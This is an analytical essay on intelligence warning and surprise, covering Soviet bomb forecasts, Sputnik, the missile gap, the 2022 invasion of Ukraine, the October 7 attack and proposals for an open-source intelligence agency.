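The Soviets tested their first bomb on August 29, 1949, five days after the last of these reports. The first forecast had missed by only four months. Steury observes that further analysis made the forecasts more precise but less accurate.

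Soviet secrecy left the analysts with few direct facts, so they used the American wartime project as a yardstick. In June 1947 they assumed the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The first American bomb exploded 31 months later. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit".

Steury considers the American timetable a bad guide because the Soviets had spies, German scientists and published American information, and knew that a bomb would work. But the Soviets took 32 months from starting their first reactor in December 1946 to testing a bomb, almost exactly as long as the Americans. By this calculation, the American timetable was a good guide, and the main mistake was in choosing the starting date.

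The later forecasts slipped toward 1953 mainly because of uranium. The United States had nearly all the known high-grade ore, while the Soviets often had to use ore containing 1–2% uranium. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment for processing it. In July 1948 the CIA admitted to President Truman that it had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves (*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, 1948). It raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviets could make but left the date of the first one unchanged. Keeping the date was partly reasonable, since an ore shortage limits the number of bombs more directly than the date of the first. For the same reason, however, the shortage had never been strong evidence for a date as late as 1953.

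### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The analysts had evidence that the Soviet program was much larger than they thought. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the factory had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. He wrongly reported that the calcium was for slowing a process, according to Lowenhaupt's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*. Research showed that very pure calcium could be used to extract uranium metal from ore.

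By January 1947 the factory was shipping 30 tons of high-purity calcium a month, while the whole United States produced 3–5 tons a year. Only the production of uranium metal could explain so much calcium of such purity. In July, shipping papers showed three rail cars of it going to a uranium plant near Moscow. The analysts calculated that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, which suggested that they were building two large reactors to produce plutonium, the explosive in the first Soviet bomb.

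The same analysts dismissed this conclusion because their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves was too low to support such a program. They had taken the reserves from prewar geological surveys, but by 1946 the Soviets were also mining deposits in the Urals that the surveys did not include. The analysts used the surveys to reject the calcium evidence instead of treating it as a reason to doubt the surveys. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked on the problem at the CIA, blamed hubris. Steury adds that most of the analysts were scientists, who may have trusted geological data more than reports from spies.

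If the analysts had read the calcium evidence correctly, they would have seen that "mid-1953" depended on a doubtful figure, and they might have returned to the wider range they gave in 1946. They still would not have known the date of the test. As in Iran, better analysis would more likely have made the forecast less confident than made it correct.

By July 1949 the agencies had better information but still did not know which route to plutonium the Soviets had chosen. The kind of reactor the agencies had in mind needs either heavy water or very pure graphite. In a note on that month's estimate, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote that there was proof of a large heavy-water program but "not even low grade rumors" of suitable graphite. He wrote that the Soviets could not have a bomb before mid-1951 if they used only heavy water, but that nobody could rule out graphite. The Soviets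 did in fact use graphite, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains. The estimate still put the first Soviet bomb too late, even though, according to Arneson, it deliberately erred on the side of safety for military planners by assuming that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly.

The forecasters were also busy with other work. Their office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb. Months before the test, a committee investigating the office criticized its poor coordination of scientific intelligence.

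### Why detection worked when prediction failed

On September 3, 1949, an Air Force weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters that could catch radioactive dust. Technicians found traces of the dust on the filters. The first *Report of Surveilance* listed four possible causes, including a volcano north of Japan and gases from an American plutonium plant in Washington State, and did not immediately conclude that the Soviets had tested a bomb.

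This was the 112th alert from the detection system, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. According to Burr (2009), a historian at the National Security Archive, the Air Force checked it by sending more planes to collect samples, while the British sent up their own flights and the Navy tested rainwater. Separate laboratories analyzed the debris and found that it came from a recent plutonium explosion. Truman announced the discovery on September 23. The announcement probably stunned Stalin, who did not know the Americans could detect a test.

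Detection had several advantages over prediction. The Soviets could hide a factory but could not keep the debris of an explosion inside their borders. The Americans had learned what to look for by sampling the air after their own tests, and they did not need to assume anything about uranium reserves or Soviet industry. A false alarm required only more flights and laboratory work, not mobilizing an army, so 111 false alarms did not discredit the next alarm. Governments rarely have such an easy way to check a warning of attack.

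The success depended partly on timing. The Army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, had ordered the system in September 1947, but routine operations began only in the spring of 1949. When Moscow claimed to have had the bomb since 1947, well-informed sources in Washington told reporters that the United States would almost certainly have noticed an earlier test (*Grave Doubts Held*). There had been no earlier test, but the network was too new to justify their confidence.

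Three days before Truman's announcement, CIA analysts issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. On September 9, their director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, had already told Truman about the radioactivity, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019). Burr attributes the outdated estimate to the forecasters' isolation from the scientific work. Information failed to pass between parts of the same government, which is the kind of failure Zegart describes.

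Hillenkoetter told Congress in October that the forecast was wrong by only "a few months" and that he did not think the agencies had been surprised. The error was that small only when measured from the earliest possible date, mid-1950. Senator Brien McMahon then read out the most probable date. Giving both dates is honest, but critics should judge a forecaster mainly by the date he called most likely.

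The agencies then overestimated how soon the bomb would matter militarily. In October 1949 Air Force analysts judged that Soviet bombers could already attack the American Northwest with atomic weapons, but the Soviets had only a handful of usable bombs even by the end of 1951. The bomb did have large political effects. It helped persuade American officials to call for a huge military buildup, and it made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South.

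### Warnings before Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. The satellite weighed about 180 pounds and did little except send out radio beeps. Both superpowers had announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific project that ran from July 1957 to December 1958.

Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, trace the CIA's warnings before the launch. In a December 1955 national estimate, the agency judged that the Soviets could launch a simple satellite by 1958. In March 1957 it judged in another estimate that they could do so that year and would probably make a major effort to be first. Richard Bissell, a senior CIA official, had urged as early as 1954 that the United States launch a satellite first for the sake of prestige. In May 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, an adviser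 to President Eisenhower, called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose".

Eisenhower did not think of launching a satellite as a race. In 1955 his administration chose the Navy's Vanguard project, even though the Army could have launched a satellite about a year sooner on a modified version of a rocket it already had. It chose Vanguard because the project carried better scientific instruments, kept military missile technology secret and avoided delaying the missile program. Eisenhower also wanted a peaceful satellite to establish that any country could fly over another in space, which would make it easier to send up spy satellites later. Sputnik helped to establish that principle by passing over other countries.

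The agencies were less sure of the date. On July 5, 1957, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, wrote that the evidence was too weak even to estimate the probability of a launch at a particular time. A report twelve days later quoted a Soviet scientist as saying "this September or October". But on September 30, four days before the launch, the CIA reported that another scientist had said the satellite was still being tested.

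Eloise Page, who worked in the CIA's collection branch, said in an interview years later that by May 1957 her unit had a launch window for Sputnik of September 20 to October 4. According to Page, Colonel Jack White, who headed the committee that could have passed this on, refused to do so because he did not believe anything the Soviets said. Ryan and Keeley found no report from before July that gave those months for the launch, so Page may have remembered the information as earlier or more certain than it was.

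### Was Sputnik an intelligence surprise?

Sputnik shocked the American public. Newspapers accused the CIA of failing to give warning, and a congressman said it had been "asleep at the switch". Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", but few people believed him. He kept quiet about the intelligence that reassured him, which included photographs from U-2 spy planes. In November, Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but Eisenhower refused.

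Ryan and Keeley, writing in the CIA's own journal, conclude that Sputnik was an intelligence success. The historian Vince Houghton suspected in Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017) that documents like theirs sometimes exist to protect the agency. His caution is fair, especially about Page's memories, but most of their evidence comes from papers written before the launch, which nobody could have adjusted afterwards to fit it.

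The CIA was more modest when it reviewed its estimates in 1958. The reviewers noted that the agency had correctly judged the Soviets capable of a launch in 1957, "yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite". The analysts had given good strategic warning without reliable tactical warning. It is useful to distinguish what a country can do from what it will do, since it may act years after it becomes able to, or never.

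The launch of Sputnik therefore surprised the public but not the government, which expected a satellite at about that time. Knowing the exact date would probably not have changed Eisenhower's decisions, because he already knew that the Soviets might go first. His mistake was to underestimate the public reaction, which his advisers had foreseen. In that respect Sputnik was a policy failure, although a government could reasonably have accepted some embarrassment in return for the advantages he wanted.

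American intelligence did worse with an event that was more important militarily, the Soviets' first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) on August 21, 1957. The missile could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviets announced the test on August 26, and three days later the CIA's deputy director told a congressional committee that the agency could neither confirm nor deny the claim. The Americans had expected the Soviets to develop this capability but had trouble confirming that they had it, whereas they had quickly confirmed the atomic bomb test after failing to predict its date.

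### The missile gap

Sputnik showed that the Soviets had a powerful rocket, and many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. Experts who reviewed the CIA's work after the launch told Dulles that the United States was two to three years behind in ballistic missiles. Data from U-2 flights had persuaded Eisenhower that the gap was much smaller, but the flights had photographed only part of the Soviet Union.

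In August 1958 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. In June 1961 the agencies still put the force at 50 to 100 launchers. By September they had cut the figure to between 10 and 25. The Soviets actually had about four. Their first ICBM was huge, expensive and slow to prepare for launch, so they built few and waited for better models.

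The forecast of 500 was an estimate of what Soviet factories could produce if leaders gave the missile priority. Three months earlier, the CIA's reviewers had warned against confusing what the Soviets could do with what they would do. American analysts explained in a later estimate, published by the State Department, that cost and a shortage of skilled workers had limited Soviet long-range forces, and that Soviet planners had concentrated on Europe and Asia. These explanations concerned Soviet choices, which nobody could infer from factory capacity.

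The missile gap looks like an overcorrection, since agencies that had once underestimated Soviet weapons now overestimated them. Politics and military budgets contributed to it along with the fear of another miss. Senator Stuart Symington had been claiming since before Sputnik that the Soviets were ahead in missiles, the Air Force wanted money for its own missiles, and Democrats used the issue against Eisenhower's party in the 1960 election.

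### Remedies and what the schools can claim

The government broke up the Office of Reports and Estimates in late 1950, partly because the office had missed the Soviet bomb. After Sputnik, the CIA set up a task force on guided missiles that brought together analysts, spies and technical experts. The most effective remedy was probably the spy satellite. The Americans began recovering film from orbit in August 1960, and the photographs were a main reason the estimate of Soviet launchers fell sharply in 1961.

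In February 1958 the Defense Department founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) to run advanced projects, at first mainly in space and missile defense, that the armed services had been fighting over. NASA, a civilian agency, took over most of the space work within the year. ARPA was supposed to keep the United States far enough ahead that a rival's invention would do less harm, rather than to forecast what the Soviets would invent. This is close to Betts's advice to prepare for surprise. Yet a lack of technology had not caused the embarrassment over Sputnik. The Army launched the first American satellite on January 31, 1958, before ARPA existed, using the kind of rocket that Eisenhower's administration had passed over in 1955.

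Betts can cite Eisenhower as a leader who received good warning but discounted the part that did not fit his beliefs. The calcium evidence also supports Betts, because more evidence did not help analysts who were already sure about the uranium. The missile gap shows that a government can correct one error and then make the opposite one.

The reformists can answer that several of these mistakes had ordinary remedies. Had the office assigned someone to write a full estimate of the Soviet bomb, it might have noticed that its two sets of figures conflicted. If Page's memory is accurate, one officer held back her reports, which no single officer should have been able to do. Levite's emphasis on collection also fits the missile gap well, since analysts argued for years about Soviet factories and then settled most of the dispute with photographs. But it is easier to count launchers in photographs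 than to learn from them what a government plans to build next.

The detection system is the best evidence against Betts's view that safeguards decay. Officials created it before the Soviet test it was meant to detect, and Burr reports that the Air Force was still running it sixty years later. It had its own staff, a routine task and a steady supply of foreign tests to detect, so its survival did not depend on anyone remembering the surprise of 1949.

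## Ukraine in 2022 and October 7, 2023 as tests of the schools

In late 2021, commercial satellite images showed Russian troops gathering near Ukraine. American and British agencies also learned what Russia intended to do with the troops, and they warned of an invasion months before it began on February 24, 2022. Israeli intelligence had a copy of Hamas's plan of attack before October 7, 2023, but Hamas still took Israel by surprise that day.

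Collectors obtained vital information in both cases, so they mainly test the later stages, when analysts interpret the information and leaders decide whether to act. The comparison is inexact because the Americans and British were warning about an attack on another country, while Israel was itself the target. Russia also needed about 150,000 troops, which it couldn't hide, whereas Hamas only needed to get a few thousand men over a fence near their homes.

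### The public warning about Ukraine

In early November 2021 President Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow to tell Putin's government that the United States knew what Russia was preparing. A month later American officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, perhaps as soon as early 2022.

The two governments then published intelligence they would normally have kept secret. On January 22 the British Foreign Office said Moscow was considering Yevhen Murayev, a Ukrainian politician, as the head of a puppet government. On February 3 American officials said Russia had a plan to film a faked Ukrainian attack and use it as a pretext for war. On February 18 Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade and would attack Kyiv.

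These disclosures made Russian pretexts less believable and probably helped the allies agree quickly on sanctions, but they did not stop the invasion. They also put the agencies' reputation at risk. News reports citing American officials gave February 16 as a likely date, and that day passed without an invasion. If Putin had then sent his troops home, many people would have remembered the disclosures as a false alarm even if the warnings had been correct, a problem Betts described.

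### Who doubted it, and what the agencies got wrong

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained on January 28 that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. He told *The Washington Post* that August that a public warning the previous autumn would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month and left it too weak to resist. Ukrainians had also watched Russia mass troops in the spring of 2021 without invading. Their government declared a state of emergency only on February 23, the day before the attack.

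Ukrainian commanders also wrongly expected the main attack in the east, according to a 2022 study for the British institute RUSI by Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, a Ukrainian general, and three co-authors. As a result, the Russians north of Kyiv outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1. By Betts's definition, Ukraine suffered strategic surprise after months of public warning. The Ukrainian case nearly fits an empty cell in Dahl's table, the one for precise warning and unreceptive leaders.

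Several European governments were doubtful too, partly because the same American and British agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, Bruno Kahl, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. General Thierry Burkhard, who commanded the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much.

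The Americans were wrong about how the war would go. General Mark Milley, the country's senior military officer, reportedly told lawmakers in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. In March Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the agencies had predicted the invasion better than they had predicted the Russian army's difficulties. At the same hearing General Scott Berrier, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, said he had wrongly questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight. American officials had made the opposite mistake in August 2021, when the Afghan army collapsed much faster than most of them expected.

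The French were right that an invasion would do Russia great harm but wrong that this would deter Putin. Sherman Kent's analysts had reasoned the same way about Khrushchev and Cuba in 1962. The Americans correctly predicted the invasion. They had better sources than the French, but they also expected Russia to win quickly, which made an invasion look less foolish to them. Their success may have come partly from sharing this mistaken expectation with Putin.

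### What Israel knew about Hamas's plan

Israeli intelligence obtained an early version of Hamas's plan in 2018 and a detailed one in the spring of 2022. It named the plan "Jericho Wall". Under the plan, which gave no date for the attack, Hamas would open with rockets, use drones to knock out the cameras and remote-controlled guns on the border fence, and overrun the army's Gaza Division with gunmen on motorcycles and paragliders.

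Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that most senior officers took Hamas's plan as a guide to the forces it hoped to build, not as an operation it was about to carry out. The army's Southern Command had prepared for, at most, several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. On October 7, some 5,500 came through 114 breaches in the fence, according to the military figures in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. They and their allies killed about 1,200 people and abducted 251.

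The army also handled the plan carelessly. Its Operations Directorate discussed it only twice in 2022. Some senior officers who reviewed it in the year before the attack did not know that its core dated from 2018, so they couldn't see that Hamas had been working on it for five years. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, first heard of the plan about two weeks into the war, according to Ynetnews.

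According to testimony described by Ynetnews, only two or three fairly junior analysts insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. One of them, known as "V.", worked in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. Shortly before the attack, V. warned senior intelligence officers in an e-mail that Jericho Wall was "no longer a plan only on paper", according to IDA, an American defense research institute. Hamas was already practicing it. Young women soldiers who watched the border on screens had also seen Hamas build a replica of an Israeli observation post and train to hit it with drones, but their superiors dismissed their reports.

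The dominant belief was that Israel had deterred Hamas. The main evidence was that Hamas had stayed out of two short rounds of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, another Gaza group, in 2022 and 2023. This evidence was weak because a group saving its strength for a larger attack would also have stayed out.

A false alarm in late September 2023 strengthened the belief. The political scientist Janice Gross Stein writes in *Bringing Politics Back In* that Southern Command feared a limited raid around the Day of Atonement, so the army sent extra infantry to the border and put the air force on alert. When no attack came, officers concluded that Hamas was afraid of them. The army denies that it had received warnings of a raid. At about the same time, "red teams" assigned to challenge the accepted view of Hamas reported that they largely agreed with it.

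### The last night

At about 11 p.m. on October 6 an intelligence officer learned that a well-known Hamas commander seemed to be preparing for a raid. Senior officers discussed the report by telephone around midnight and decided that Hamas was holding an exercise. Hamas fighters then switched on phones with Israeli SIM cards, which they would need inside Israel. The Shin Bet, the domestic intelligence service, discounted this because about as many cards had become active at the same time the year before, according to its own inquiry (summarized in Michigan Public, 2025).

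The comparison with the earlier SIM cards may have misled the Shin Bet. According to one Ynetnews account, Hamas had originally planned to invade during the Jewish holidays of autumn 2022 but postponed the attack. If the earlier SIM cards were part of those plans, the Shin Bet treated preparations for a real attack as proof that the signal was harmless.

A technical system in Unit 8200 was down from 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. Senior officials apparently never received the report of the fault, so they may have taken the lack of further evidence as reassuring. When they consulted again at about 3 a.m., they still judged that Hamas was training or, at worst, preparing a small kidnapping. The Shin Bet sent a small team south. The offices of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his defense minister received reports during the night, but the military secretaries did not wake either man. The attack began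 at 6:29 a.m.

Even a low-effort alert might have achieved little by then. According to Ynetnews' *IDF probe*, soldiers at the Paga outpost carried out their usual dawn readiness drill that morning, but they had never trained for a large raid. The attackers still broke into the outpost, and 18 soldiers died in the fighting in the area.

### What the inquiries have found

The army published its first inquiries in February 2025. In a summary reported in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), it admitted that officers had wrongly assumed for years that Hamas was neither interested in a large war nor preparing for one. It added that Hamas had deliberately encouraged this belief. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) quotes the army's finding of a "broad failure in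 intelligence gathering and research".

In November 2025, however, a committee of outside experts found that army units already had "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" and did not act on it, according to TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*. The two findings are compatible, because Israel had Hamas's attack plan but knew little about when Hamas would use it. Military intelligence had almost stopped collecting intelligence on Hamas's battalion and brigade commanders, and only three junior people remained in the department responsible for warning of an invasion.

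Retired general Roni Numa has led a separate inquiry into Jericho Wall. Preliminary findings, reported in Arabic by Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, support the expert committee. According to them, the army had enough information but misinterpreted it, and the belief that Hamas was deterred lasted through the terms of three chiefs of staff. Numa was also surprised that some units thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who understood Arabic and its culture. In October 2026, a former investigator complained in an interview reported by the Israeli news site Srugim that the panel had published no report ten months after its appointment.

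The army nevertheless declared its investigations complete that month. None of them judged the politicians (Benson, *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack*, 2026). On November 25 Israel's parliament gave preliminary approval, by 65 votes to 50, to a state commission that could do so, but the bill still had to pass three more votes (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *Knesset advances bill to create Oct. 7 inquiry commission*, 2026). The official record therefore contains much more about soldiers' mistakes than about ministers', whatever their real shares of the blame.

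### Did political priorities decide which warnings leaders heard?

Stein accepts that bias and poor organization contributed to the surprise. Senior officers explained away evidence that Hamas was preparing to invade, and a rigid hierarchy kept junior soldiers from challenging them. But she argues that psychology can explain how people protect a belief, not which belief they will protect. To explain which one, she looks to the priorities of political leaders.

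Netanyahu's coalition, formed in December 2022, depended on two far-right parties whose main aim was to expand Israeli settlements in the West Bank. A quiet Hamas in Gaza suited them because it kept the Palestinians divided and freed troops for the West Bank. Ministers therefore had no reason to question officers who said that Hamas was deterred. On October 7, Israel had 21 or 22 battalions in the West Bank but only about 400 combat soldiers and a dozen tanks near Gaza.

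The same leaders resisted intelligence that threatened their plans. In March and July 2023, the head of research in military intelligence wrote to Netanyahu that the conflict over his judicial reforms made Israel look weak and was encouraging Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas to attack. The head of the Shin Bet told him in July that war was coming. Netanyahu called such warnings exaggerated and made it known that he expected detailed evidence in future. Stein concludes that no organizational or technical fix can remove the political causes of surprise.

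Her argument explains well why nobody at the top asked hard questions. It is less convincing about Jericho Wall, the detailed plan that officers dismissed in the spring of 2022, when Naftali Bennett led a different coalition. The Shin Bet also seems to have misread Hamas without any push from ministers. Isaac (2026) reports in *‘Shocking Lack of Understanding' of Hamas’s Intentions, Internal Report Reveals* that an internal paper from two days before the attack discussed how to negotiate a long ceasefire. That paper became public a day after the Shin Bet's former head sued Netanyahu for defamation, and Netanyahu promoted the story, so it may give a selective picture.

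The deployment of troops is also ambiguous evidence, because the West Bank was a real source of attacks. World Israel News' *Hamas lured Israel's focus from Gaza to Judea and Samaria* (2026) reports that an Israeli investigation raised the possibility that Hamas stirred up violence there as a diversion, though several former intelligence officials doubted it.

What Netanyahu knew is also unclear. Stein writes that no report of the plan reached him, while Ynetnews reports that he learned of the early version in 2018. Netanyahu published a 55-page account in 2026. Ronen Bergman and Yuval Robovitz (2026) reply in a Hebrew investigation for Ynet, *The Document Netanyahu Published Is Full of Lies and Distortions*, that the plan did reach him and that the Mossad had concluded that Hamas was not deterred. If they are right, October 7 was more of a policy failure than the army's inquiries suggest.

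Stein's comparison with 1973 weakens her remedy. Israel's leaders repeatedly questioned their intelligence chief before that war, as she thinks Netanyahu should have done, but the chief misled them about whether a secret listening system was switched on. Leaders who ask good questions still need honest answers, and an organization can take steps to make those more likely.

### Surprise as a weapon of the weak

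Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, treats the October 7 attack as a typical case. In his version of Handel's theory, surprise briefly removes the opponent from the battlefield, so an attacker can do things that would be impossible against an alert enemy. Surprise appeals most to the weaker side, because that side can't win an ordinary fight. Hamas hoped to seize a corridor from Gaza to the West Bank. It had no chance of doing so against a prepared army, but it got about halfway.

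The stronger side thinks mainly about that ordinary fight. Israeli officers judged correctly that Hamas would lose to their army, but they concluded that the plan was a fantasy without considering how far Hamas could get before the army arrived. This is Handel's paradox about risky operations. Once the surprise wore off, Israel's greater strength mattered again, and Hamas and Gaza suffered terribly. Raad Saad, the Hamas officer who drew up Jericho Wall, had predicted this and lost his post after opposing the attack.

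The theory also fits Pearl Harbor and September 11, but it doesn't fit Ukraine in 2022 or Kuwait in 1990, where the attacker was the stronger side. Weak attackers need surprise more, but strong ones use it when they can, so a government that watches only its weaker enemies would miss some attacks. The theory also explains the victim's mistake better than it helps governments avoid it, because most far-fetched plans really are fantasies.

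### How the schools score

| Explanation | Ukraine | Fact against it | October 7 | Fact against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthodox school | Mostly right | Biden's government believed the warning and acted on it | Mostly right | Nobody told the chief of staff about the plan |
| Reformist school | Partly right | Kyiv received the warning and still doubted it | Partly right | The red teams endorsed the accepted view |
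| Political priorities | Partly right | French intelligence doubted the invasion on military grounds | Partly right | Officers dismissed the plan under an earlier government |
| Handel's theory | Mostly wrong | The stronger side attacked | Mostly right | Some analysts on the stronger side believed the plan |

The invasion of Ukraine fits the orthodox school's account because good intelligence did not persuade everyone who needed it, and because the agencies that foresaw the invasion misjudged the will to fight, which is hard to observe. Reformists can point out that American agencies, which in 2001 had not shared a terrorist's visa details with one another, this time shared secrets with dozens of governments and the public. That is an improvement, though nobody has shown that the 2004 reforms caused it.

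October 7 is harder to judge. Several of the defects had easy remedies, such as briefing a new chief of staff on the enemy's main attack plan and telling commanders when a warning system was down. But these remedies might have changed little. Planners were told in 2018 to study the threat, and nothing significant followed. If Halevi had been briefed, he could easily have agreed with his colleagues that Hamas was deterred. He said in November 2026 that the attack "could have been prevented", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief*, but he also said that Hamas had ranked below Iran and Hezbollah because the army did not know what Hamas intended.

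V.'s e-mail also said that the army would probably not get warning in time to prevent an attack, so it should work out how to limit the damage. Three years later the next chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave V. a certificate for intellectual courage and announced that the army was building its strategy around readiness for a surprise war (JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026)).

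## Open-source and private intelligence as a remedy

By late 2021, anyone with an internet connection could see private companies' satellite photographs of Russian troops gathering near Ukraine. Amy Zegart, who blamed September 11 on defects in the CIA and the FBI, thinks American agencies now neglect such material for similar reasons. She proposes a new agency for open-source intelligence, which is produced from publicly or commercially available information.

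### Zegart's later diagnosis

Zegart (2023) summarized her 2022 book, *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms*, for the House Intelligence Committee in *Opening Statement for the Record*. She called the present an "adapt-or-fail moment" and described five pressures on intelligence agencies.

Intelligence agencies have more threats to follow, since hackers can attack from anywhere and oceans no longer protect the United States. They also have less time. President Kennedy had 13 days to study the intelligence in the Cuban missile crisis, and President Bush had about 13 hours on September 11. Zegart suggests that a president may now have 13 minutes, although the agencies had months to warn about Ukraine. They have more data than people can read. One soldier in the Middle East counted 10,000 classified e-mails in 120 days. More people need intelligence, including voters and power-grid executives, and most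 of them have no security clearance. The agencies also compete with companies and private researchers, who can now collect information that only governments once could.

Zegart doubts that money will solve this. In her essay in *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023), she notes that the agencies failed to adapt to terrorism in the 1990s, when their budgets shrank. She thinks they are struggling with new technology now, although spending rose by 49% in real terms between 2001 and 2022. Since they have done badly with both little money and a lot, she reasons that the cause is probably organizational. This evidence is weaker than her catalogue of ignored reforms before September 11, because she has no similar count for technology. She also admits that the agencies did well against al-Qaeda after 2001, when they had both more money and new structures.

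### A nineteenth agency

The United States has 18 intelligence organizations, but none exists mainly to work with open sources. In the Hoover Institution's *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again*, Zegart writes that "secret agencies will always favor secrets". Open-source work has no agency head to fight for its budget, and she expects it to languish among people who value classified information more. A separate open-source agency could hire engineers without making them wait months or years for a clearance. It could open offices in cities such as Austin and Seattle, and test new software on unclassified material before the secret agencies adopted it. The Cipher Brief's *Establishing an Independent Open Source Agency Without Security Clearances* goes further and proposes an agency outside the intelligence community.

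Betts discusses the same proposal for a separate open-source agency in the collection by Immerman and colleagues. He agrees that most information on most issues is not secret and that analysts need all of it. But he thinks the government should put stealing secrets first, because nobody else can do it as well. He expects a separate agency to grow enormous, because open information is almost unlimited, and fears that other agencies would use it as an excuse to ignore open sources even more.

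The history gives Zegart some support. The September 11 Commission had already recommended an open-source agency. Lawfare's *Why the U.S. Intelligence Community Needs an OSINT Agency* reports that John Negroponte, the first director of national intelligence, instead created an Open Source Center within the CIA. CSIS's *The IC's New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right* adds that the organization responsible for most open-source work has moved repeatedly within the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Yet secret agencies evidently use open material a great deal, even if they organize it badly. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, told the House in 2025 that open sources were the most cited material in the President's Daily Brief, according to safehousebriefing's *OSINT Keeps Expanding. Washington Is Still Catching Up* (2026).

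### Russian deployments before February 2022

On November 1, 2021, *Politico* published pictures by Maxar, an American satellite company, of tanks and artillery near Yelnya, a Russian town about 160 miles from Ukraine. Analysts checked such pictures against older ones of the same places and against videos Russians had posted of trains carrying tanks. The Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of Russian investigators, looked up the numbers on railway wagons to find where the trains were going.

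These checks also helped against deception. In mid-February 2022, Russia said some of its troops were going home, and its defense ministry published a video of tanks leaving Crimea. But new Maxar pictures showed a military bridge across a river in Belarus, less than four miles from the Ukrainian border.

The most precise public warning of the invasion came from Google Maps. At about 3:15 a.m. Russian time on February 24, Jeffrey Lewis and his colleagues at the Middlebury Institute noticed that it showed a traffic jam on the road from the Russian city of Belgorod to the Ukrainian border. A radar image from another company had shown an armored column near that road, so Lewis inferred that the army was moving. The phones that Google detected probably belonged to civilians stuck at roadblocks. Putin announced the invasion more than two hours later.

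Satellite pictures could not show whether Putin meant to attack Ukraine. Even France, which has its own spy satellites, did not expect an invasion. The most revealing disclosures before the war came from secret intelligence that officials chose to publish.

People often confuse open-source evidence with secret intelligence that governments make public. Several scholars claimed in War on the Rocks that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine proved intelligence success no longer depends on secrecy, but a later writer there was doubtful. The intelligence that governments disclosed still had to be collected secretly. Open sources confirmed that the troops were there, which made the official warnings more believable to people who remembered the faulty intelligence on Iraq's weapons.

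### Centrifuges at Natanz and silos in China

Private researchers have an even better record with nuclear sites, which are large and stay in one place. In July 2020 Iran said that a fire had damaged an industrial shed under construction at Natanz, its main uranium enrichment site. Within hours David Albright and Fabian Hinz, working separately, compared the pictures Iran released with satellite images and identified the building as a plant for assembling centrifuges. Their agreement made the identification more credible, and Iran confirmed it within days. The damage was so extensive that an explosion seemed likely, but the images could not show whether anyone had sabotaged the plant.

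In 2021 researchers found two fields of new missile silos in the Chinese desert. The James Martin Center, where Lewis works, found about 120 silos near the city of Yumen, and a month later the Federation of American Scientists found about 110 more near Hami. Zegart mistakenly credits the center with more than 200. The researchers recognized the construction sites partly because the domes covering them resembled those at a known Chinese missile training area. U.S. Strategic Command then commented that the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along.

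An empty silo looks much like a full one from above, however. Lewis suggested that China might move a small number of missiles among many silos so that an enemy would not know which to attack. Counting launchers largely settled the missile gap because the Soviets had so few, but a large number of silos is harder to interpret. Zegart acknowledges that the pictures also do not show what Chinese leaders intend to do with the missiles.

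### What Washington has changed

The CIA and ODNI released a strategy for 2024 to 2026 in March 2024, according to CIA's *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout* (2024). ODNI's *The INT of First Resort*, the strategy itself, sets four goals:

- Agencies should coordinate their purchases of data and share what they buy.
- They should manage collection together, so that they don't use spies or secret satellites to learn what is already public.
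- They should adopt new tools faster.
- They should train a workforce to common standards.

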